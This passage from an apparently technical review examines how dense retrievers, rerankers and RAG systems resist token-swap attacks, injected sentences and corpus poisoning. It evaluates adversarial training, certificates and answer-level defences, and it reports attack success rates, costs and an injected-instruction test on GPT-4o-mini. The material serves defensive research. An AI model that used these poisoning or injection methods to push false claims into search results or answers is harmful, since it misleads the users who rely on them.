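| Query injection | 0.31 / −0.03 | 0.28 / 0.12 | 0.06 / −0.20 | 0.58 / 0.48 | 0.10 / 0.07 |

PGD training improved the retriever's resistance to sentence injection fairly consistently (a correlation of 0.58), but the effect was small. Even the strongest version only reduced the attack's success rate from 31.2% to 27.0%.

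Training against simple edits, HotFlip or PGD generally helped against all three of these attacks, which edit a passage step by step. It helped much less against injection, and training against simple edits made the reranker more vulnerable to injected sentences. Training against injection didn't help much against step-by-step edits, and it reduced the number of steps HotFlip needed to fool the reranker from 61.8 to 52.4.

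The two groups of attacks exploit different behaviour. A token-swap attack starts with an irrelevant passage and makes many small changes that each raise the score a little, so training against it makes the score less sensitive to small changes. Sentence injection starts with a passage that deserves a high score and adds ordinary text that barely changes it, so a model that is less sensitive to small changes will still score the passage high. To resist injection, the model has to detect text that doesn't belong, and learning to do this in ordinary prose doesn't necessarily help against a string an attacker has optimised token by token.

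Injection training also made reward models, which score chatbots' answers, more robust to simple edits, raising the average number needed for a successful attack from 98 to 163. It is unclear why the protection transferred in reward models but not in retrievers.

Even within one kind of attack, a defence can work better against the content used to train it. Tamber and Lin fine-tuned the retriever BGE-base to score passages lower if they contained an added sentence. Before this training, relevant passages with an added random sentence reached the top five 36.5% of the time on TREC Deep Learning 2019. This fell to 2.4% after training on random sentences, but only to 9.2% after training on hateful ones.

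Detectors of adversarial text have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues report in their survey that trained detectors identify known attacks with up to 99.5% accuracy but perform poorly on attacks missing from their training data. An evaluator should therefore test an adversarially trained model with at least one attack it was not trained on, as well as a stronger version of the attack used in training.

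### Does robustness cost search quality?

Tamber and colleagues conclude that developers can make retrievers more robust without giving up search quality. In an earlier paper from 2025, Tamber and Lin, who worked on both studies, found that gaining robustness clearly reduced search quality. A likely reason for the difference is that the model had to do more under the earlier defence.

The 2025 defence adds attacked passages to the contrastive loss as competitors of the relevant one:

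L = −log( e^(s⁺/τ) / (Σ e^(s/τ) + Σ e^(s_adv/τ′)) )

The first sum covers the ordinary passages in the batch, including the relevant one, and the second covers the attacked passages. Suppose a relevant passage's score falls from 0.80 to 0.79 when someone adds an unrelated sentence. The 2026 penalty is zero because the score didn't rise. The altered passage still adds about 0.31 to the 2025 loss if both temperatures are 0.01, so training keeps pushing its score down as if it were irrelevant, even though it still answers the query.

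The temperature τ′ controls how much weight training gives to attacked passages. For an attacked passage that scores 0.70, raising τ′ from 0.01 to 0.011 makes its term in the sum about 580 times smaller. The table shows how τ′ affects search quality, again measured by nDCG@10. The middle column covers MS MARCO queries like those used in training, and the last column shows the average over six other collections.

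| Version of BGE-base | Random sentence: top-five rate | TREC Deep Learning 2019 | Six other collections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 36.5% | 70.2 | 50.3 |
| Fine-tuned without attacks | – | 70.9 | 48.0 |
| Random sentences, τ′ = 0.01 | 2.4% | 70.9 | 40.8 |
| Random sentences, τ′ = 0.011 | 5.8% | 71.0 | 44.0 |
| Hateful sentences, τ′ = 0.01 | 9.2% | 69.9 | 43.7 |

A developer who tested only on MS MARCO would have seen no drop in the score. On the other collections, fine-tuning without attacks lowered the score by 2.3 points, and the strongest defence lowered it by another 7.2. The attacked passages caused the largest drop on FiQA, a set of financial questions, where the score fell from 39.6 to 25.8.

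Legitimate documents can resemble attacked ones, which may explain part of this loss. Tamber and Lin also trained classifiers to filter out injected passages. The classifier trained on hateful sentences wrongly flagged 12.6% of FiQA's passages, apparently because forum posts contain informal language and swear words. The one trained on random sentences flagged 3.2% of FiQA and 1.2% of MS MARCO, or about 100,000 MS MARCO passages. Some of those passages do combine unrelated sentences, because the software that extracted them from web pages ran separate parts of a page together.

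The 2026 retriever's average improvement from 57.0 to 57.7 was also uneven across datasets. Quality rose on eight of the twelve and fell on four, including FiQA and SciFact, which each lost a point. Nearly half of the gain came from Climate-FEVER, a collection of claims about the climate, where the score rose from 31.3 to 35.4. The strongest PGD training also raised the average above the original model's, but it lowered the score on Natural Questions from 51.6 to 42.5. Because an average can hide a loss this large, an operator should check quality on documents and queries like their own before adopting a defence.

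These results don't support a fixed trade-off between robustness and quality. Mild penalties can act as useful extra training, while penalties that force a model to reject partly relevant text make it worse at finding such text. The only evidence that a retriever can become more robust without losing quality comes from the milder defence, which leaves it vulnerable to every HotFlip attack in the test.

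### Robustness at larger scale

In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) asked whether larger models and more training data make retrievers predictably more robust. They trained BERT models with 0.5 to 87 million parameters, excluding token embeddings, on 30,000 to 480,000 query-passage pairs. They then attacked nine documents for each of 1,000 queries by substituting synonyms, and measured the models' loss on the attacked lists.

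With standard training, the loss under attack tended to fall with size but fluctuated too much to fit a formula. After adversarial training with the perturbation-invariant method, the loss was lower at every size and followed a power law:

loss = (M / model size)^μ + δ

M, μ and δ are constants fitted to the results, and δ is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model. The curve explained 91% of the variation with model size. A similar curve for the amount of data explained 99.5%, but it has three constants and only five data points, so a close fit is easy to get. The two curves also predict different losses for the largest model trained on the most data, about 0.22 and 0.09, so the constants are a poor basis for forecasts.

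The more useful finding is that the robustness of undefended models varied irregularly with size, so a developer can't safely test a small version of an ordinary retriever and assume that a larger one will be more robust by a known amount. Adversarial training may remove some of this irregularity by exposing every model to the same attack. But the study measured average loss under one synonym attack, and a smooth trend in that measure may not hold for gibberish, injected sentences or the worst case. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is also about 90 times larger than the largest model tested.

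Liu and colleagues did find a trade-off. Of the four training methods they compared, adversarial training gave the best robustness but poor search quality. They propose adjusting the balance during training by minimising

ω ℓ_R + (1 − ω) ℓ_E

where ℓ_R is the loss on robustness examples and ℓ_E is the loss on ordinary ones. When ℓ_E is high relative to ℓ_R, the method lowers ω so that training concentrates on search quality, and in the opposite case it raises ω. The aim is to reach the point where neither goal can improve further without harming the other. They estimate that this scales up to 2.5 times as efficiently as standard training. However, their robustness score in this experiment averages resistance to attack with performance on unfamiliar collections, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit concerned attacks.

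### What extra edits are worth

Whether 24 steps instead of 16 is a real improvement depends on the attack budget. For a known query and a budget of 512 steps, HotFlip succeeded every time both before and after combined training. Because a success rate can't exceed 100%, this lower bound equals the worst case for the tested passages, which the defence didn't change. With a budget of 20 edits, the same defence might have stopped many of the attacks.

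The average number of steps doesn't show how many attacks would fail under a step limit. An average of 24 could mean that every attack took 24 steps, or that half took 8 and half took 40. With a limit of 20, the defence would stop all of the attacks in the first case and half in the second. Papers should therefore plot the success rate against the number of edits. Small budgets can also make a defence look stronger than it is. With a search of up to 128 steps, strong simple-edit training seemed to reduce the success rate of simple edits on the retriever from 72.2% to 9.3%, but with the full search the drop was only from 99.7% to 78.0%.

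Computing time is rarely a serious obstacle for an attacker. On the retriever, simple edits needed an average of 63 steps before combined training and 163 after it, or about 16,000 and 42,000 scored candidates. Chang and colleagues paid OpenAI about $0.21 for 150,000 vectors. At that price, the cost of the attack would rise from roughly two cents to six. An attacker with a copy of the model would pay only for a little more time on a graphics card. Both costs are trivial compared with the possible profit from advertising a product.

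Extra edits matter more when the attacker has to keep the text presentable. MS MARCO passages average about 58 words, so swapping 24 tokens would change a large part of one and make a reader or a perplexity filter more likely to notice. This protects an existing page whose author wants to preserve its meaning, but does little against someone who plants a new passage and doesn't mind if the second half is gibberish. Context swaps weaken the protection even for existing pages, because they took only 44 steps on average against the combined retriever and often leave readable sentences.

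The extra steps also matter if the attacker has to plant every draft in a live search system to score it, because planting 42,000 drafts instead of 16,000 would give the operator more chances to notice the attack. But such an attacker would probably optimise on another model first, and Tamber and colleagues didn't test whether their defences make transferred attacks less successful.

They also tested only known queries. Passages aimed at many unseen queries have a smaller similarity margin, so adversarial training might protect better against corpus poisoning than HotFlip's 100% success rate suggests. One could test this by running GASLITE against the standard and combined retrievers, with ten passages per concept and new test queries.

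## Can robustness be proved instead of tested?

Attacks give a lower bound on the worst-case damage to a model, while certificates, which are mathematical guarantees that no permitted change can succeed, give an upper bound. If an attack succeeds on 30% of queries and certificates cover another 15%, the worst-case success rate is between 30% and 85%. The other 55% remain undecided because a proof can fail even when the query is safe. Researchers have certified some rerankers against word replacements in documents already on the shortlist, but no one appears to have certified a dense retriever against inserted passages.

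### The top-K guarantee

Wu, Zhang and colleagues, who developed the PRADA synonym attack, also developed a certificate for rankers in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022). They call a ranker certified top-K robust on a list if no document below rank K can enter the top K when an attacker may replace every word of a document, but only with words from a fixed synonym list.

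That still leaves too many versions of a document to check one by one, so Wu and colleagues use randomised smoothing, a technique from image classification that *SAFER* (2020) had applied to text classifiers. Their method, CertDR, makes copies of a document d by replacing each word with a random choice from a set of its closest synonyms. The smoothed score f̄(q, d) is the average score of these copies, on a scale from 0 to 1.

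An average is easier to bound because the original and the attacked document share many of their possible copies. Suppose the attacker replaces "film" with "movie", and the two words' synonym sets have nine of their ten members in common. The two documents' random copies then overlap by 90%. If the attacker replaces E words with overlaps o₁ to o_E, the copies overlap by the product of these numbers. The ranker gives identical copies identical scores, so only the remaining share can raise the average:

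f̄(q, d′) ≤ f̄(q, d) + o_d, where o_d = 1 − o₁ × o₂ × … × o_E

Each overlap is the smallest that any listed synonym would produce, so the bound covers the attacker's best choice. A list gets a certificate if

f̄(q, d_K) − f̄(q, d_{K+1}) − max o_d > 0

Here d_K and d_{K+1} are the documents at ranks K and K + 1, and the maximum is over all documents below rank K. Wu and colleagues estimate the scores from 1,000 random copies and allow for a sampling error of 0.086, which keeps the chance of a false certificate to at most 5% per list.

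### A worked example

Suppose that the 10th-ranked document has a smoothed score of 0.75 and the 11th has 0.35, a margin of 0.40, and that every replaceable word has an overlap of 0.9.

| Words the attacker may replace | Largest possible gain | Gain plus sampling error | Certificate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.186 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.357 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.430 | No |
| 20 | 0.878 | 0.964 | No |

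With a margin of 0.30, the certificate would cover only two replacements.

An attacker who is allowed to replace four words could still fail, because the bound allows for a ranker that gives the highest possible score to every copy that only the attacked document can produce, and real rankers are rarely that extreme. Wu and colleagues prove that the bound for a single document can't be improved without knowing more about the ranker. But the condition for the whole list could be tighter. It adds the largest o_d to the highest score below rank K, even when the two belong to different documents, so checking each document separately might certify more lists.

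In their experiments, the attacker can replace every word that has a synonym. A long document can still get a certificate if most of its words have no synonyms, or share one set with all their synonyms, because the overlap for those words is 1.

### Certified rates and their cost

The table gives the percentage of 200 MS MARCO queries with a certificate, for lists of 100 candidates.

| K | BERT, full documents | BERT, passages | BM25, full documents | BM25, passages |
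| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15.5 | 14.0 | 3.0 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 13.0 | 15.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Sampling error alone rules out most certificates for large K. A certificate requires a gap of more than 0.086 between the scores on either side of the cutoff. All scores lie between 0 and 1, so at most 11 gaps between neighbouring documents can be that large. A list of 100 documents has 99 possible cutoffs, so at least 88 of them can't get a certificate, however robust the ranker is. More copies would reduce the error, but halving it takes four times as many.

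Smoothing also made the ranker worse at search. On full documents, BERT's mean reciprocal rank fell from 44.3 to 36.4 out of 100, and to 22.6 if the developers skipped training on randomly altered documents. Smoothing takes a lot of computation too, since scoring 100 candidates with 1,000 copies each requires 100,000 model runs per query. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) points out that smoothing certificates apply only to the smoothed model, so the operator can't avoid these drawbacks by searching with the original ranker.

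Documents can still rise on a certified list as long as they stay below rank K, and those already in the top K can change places. On certified lists, PRADA raised 40.0% of the full documents it attacked and 57.4% of the passages. The 40.0% figure probably comes from only six queries, because 3.0% of the 200 queries had a certificate at K = 10.

### Masking words instead of swapping them

CertDR's guarantee fails if the attacker uses even one word outside the synonym list. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction by hiding random words instead of replacing them. The attacker may use any new word, but many of the randomly masked copies won't show it. The paper reports top-ten certificates for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. Search quality barely changed, with a mean reciprocal rank of 34.1 when 60% of the words were hidden and 34.3 for the original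 ranker.

However, the printed proof contains an error that puts the certified rates in doubt. Suppose each copy shows k of a document's T words and the attacker changes R of them. The share of copies that show at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The average score can therefore rise by at most β × Δ, where β is the average score of the copies that show a changed word. The paper multiplies this by 1/C(T, k), the probability of one particular mask, although Δ already accounts for the probabilities of the masks.

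A ten-word document gives a counterexample to the printed formula. Each copy of the document shows one word, and the attacker changes one of the ten. If the ranker gives the changed word a score of 1 and every other word 0, the attack raises the average score from 0 to 0.1, but the formula allows a rise of at most 0.01.

Liu and colleagues also estimate β from random changes, but an attacker would choose changes that maximize it. A safe certificate would set β to 1. An attacker who changes 17 words (about 30%) of a 58-word passage with six words shown could then gain up to 0.89. The claim that the method certifies many top-ten results against changes to 30% of their text needs rechecking with the corrected bound. The masking certificates reported in *MaskPure* (2024) for news classification covered a median of only one to five changed words.

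Masking did help against published attacks. With 90% of the words masked, keyword stuffing got documents into the BERT ranker's top ten 11.9% of the time instead of 92.9%, and PRADA's success rate fell from 78.6% to 23.8%. These results don't depend on the faulty proof, but they don't guarantee robustness against an attack designed to overcome masking.

### Why inserted passages are not covered

Both methods start from a document's existing score and limit how much edits can raise it. Neither covers newly written passages, which have no original version to score. Li and colleagues describe such passages as the most established document-side threat to retrievers.

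Even adding one word to an existing document can fall outside these guarantees, because they compare texts position by position. A word added at the start shifts all the others, so it counts as changing nearly the whole text. For text classifiers, *CERT-ED* (2024) solves this by deleting random words, which gives a certificate against a limited number of insertions, deletions and replacements, though these are still counted as edits to an original text.

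No useful certificate is possible if the attacker knows the query and may insert any text, because the attacker can copy the top-ranked passage and get the same score. A useful certificate would have to cover only a restricted set of texts, such as those that open with a particular false claim, and bound the score of every text in that set.

Proving something about a passage aimed at all queries is easier, because a bound on vectors covers every possible text. Take a retriever that uses cosine similarity, and let λ be the highest average squared similarity that any single vector can have to the queries. If the k-th best passage always scores at least s, each query that a planted passage wins adds at least s² to the total. One passage can therefore reach the top k for at most

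λ / s²

of all queries. With λ = 0.09 and s = 0.6, the limit is 25%. But for ten passages the limits add up to 250%, which guarantees nothing. This simple bound is useful only for very small attacks, on retrievers whose query vectors are well spread out.

### The nearest results for dense retrievers

Recent defences for dense retrievers, such as *ProGRank* (2026), rely on attack tests instead of proofs. The closest certificate from 2025 or 2026, in *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026), is for systems that find the best text for an image. The certificate guarantees that the top result stays the same when an attacker makes small changes to the image. Corpus poisoning is the reverse problem, because the query stays the same and the attacker adds candidates.

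*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to bound how far a text's vector moves under a declared set of rewordings. If the query vector has length one, moving a passage's vector by a distance r changes its score by at most r. If the bound on r is smaller than the gap between a passage's score and the k-th best score, it could therefore certify that the passage stays out of the top k, though only for the declared rewordings.

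Smoothing could require less computation at search time for a dense retriever than for a reranker. With dot-product scoring, a query's average score over many masked copies of a passage equals its score against the copies' average vector, just as a white-box attack can replace many queries with their mean vector. An operator could compute the passage average in advance, so searches would take no longer than they do without smoothing. However, indexing MS MARCO with 1,000 copies per passage would take 8.8 billion runs of the encoder, and the certificate would still cover only edits.

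A defence designed to provide robustness certificates isn't necessarily the strongest in attack tests. *Unsupervised dense retrieval with conterfactual contrastive learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares one such defence, CertDR, with others under four attacks on dense retrieval. The attacks lowered mean reciprocal rank by 12.4% to 17.3% with CertDR, 13.5% to 19.2% with ordinary adversarial training, and 10.7% to 14.8% with perturbation-invariant training, which gives no guarantee.

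### Limiting what a few bad passages can do

Other guarantees protect the final answer instead of the ranking. RobustRAG, the system in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), has a language model answer from each retrieved passage separately and combines the answers. Each passage has limited influence on the result, so the guarantee holds for any attack that corrupts few enough of the retrieved passages.

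Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, also begin with separate answers, but use them to choose which documents to keep:

1. The language model answers the question from each document alone.
2. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. The system finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and prefers higher-ranked documents if there is a tie.
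4. The language model writes the final answer from that set.

Suppose three of ten documents are malicious and the second model detects contradictions perfectly. The seven good documents agree, so they form a consistent set. Every malicious document contradicts all the good ones, so a consistent set that includes a malicious document can have at most three members. The system therefore keeps exactly the seven good documents, and the same argument works whenever fewer than half are malicious.

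With an imperfect detector, the theorem applies only when at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and the detector rarely reports a false contradiction between two good documents. With m good documents, the rate of false contradictions must be below 1/(2m), which is 6.25% for eight documents and 1.25% for 40. The detector that Shen and colleagues use gets about 9% of an ordinary benchmark wrong and 30% of an adversarial one, although these figures include other kinds of mistakes. The theorem shows that the chance of keeping a malicious document shrinks quickly as the list grows, but it gives no figure for a list of ten.

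The table shows how accurately GPT-4o-mini answered Natural Questions from ten documents when one of them contained instructions to give a false answer.

| System | No attack | Attacked document ranked first | Attacked document ranked tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a filter that compares how each document changes a separate model's internal state. The filter removes every malicious document if malicious documents make up less than half of the list and their effects differ enough from those of the good documents. An operator can't check the second condition on a live query without knowing which documents are malicious.

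None of these systems makes the retriever more robust, and all three assume that an attacker doesn't fill most of the retrieved list. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, broke this assumption with ten ordinary-looking passages per target query, each containing the query's terms followed by a false claim. The passages filled all ten places in the list retrieved from a collection of 100,000 documents, and the language model repeated the claim for 88% of the targets. Given such a list, ReliabilityRAG would probably treat the attacker's passages as the consistent majority.

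To apply these guarantees, an operator needs an upper limit on how many planted passages can reach the top k, which attack tests can't provide. Shen and colleagues rely on web search engines' long experience with spam to keep the number low, but a document collection that anyone can edit may not have that protection.

Filtering uploads doesn't provide a reliable limit either. Pathak and Sharma prove that a filter that sees only the documents and a set of sample queries can't reliably distinguish a coordinated attack from a legitimate upload on a narrow subject. Their best trained classifier caught 4.2% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of legitimate uploads. In a simulation with planted vectors, filters that examined whole batches of uploads still let an adapted attack take 4.5 of the ten places on average. That is just below the five that ReliabilityRAG could tolerate with a perfect contradiction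 detector, but more than twice the two that its theorem allows with an imperfect one.
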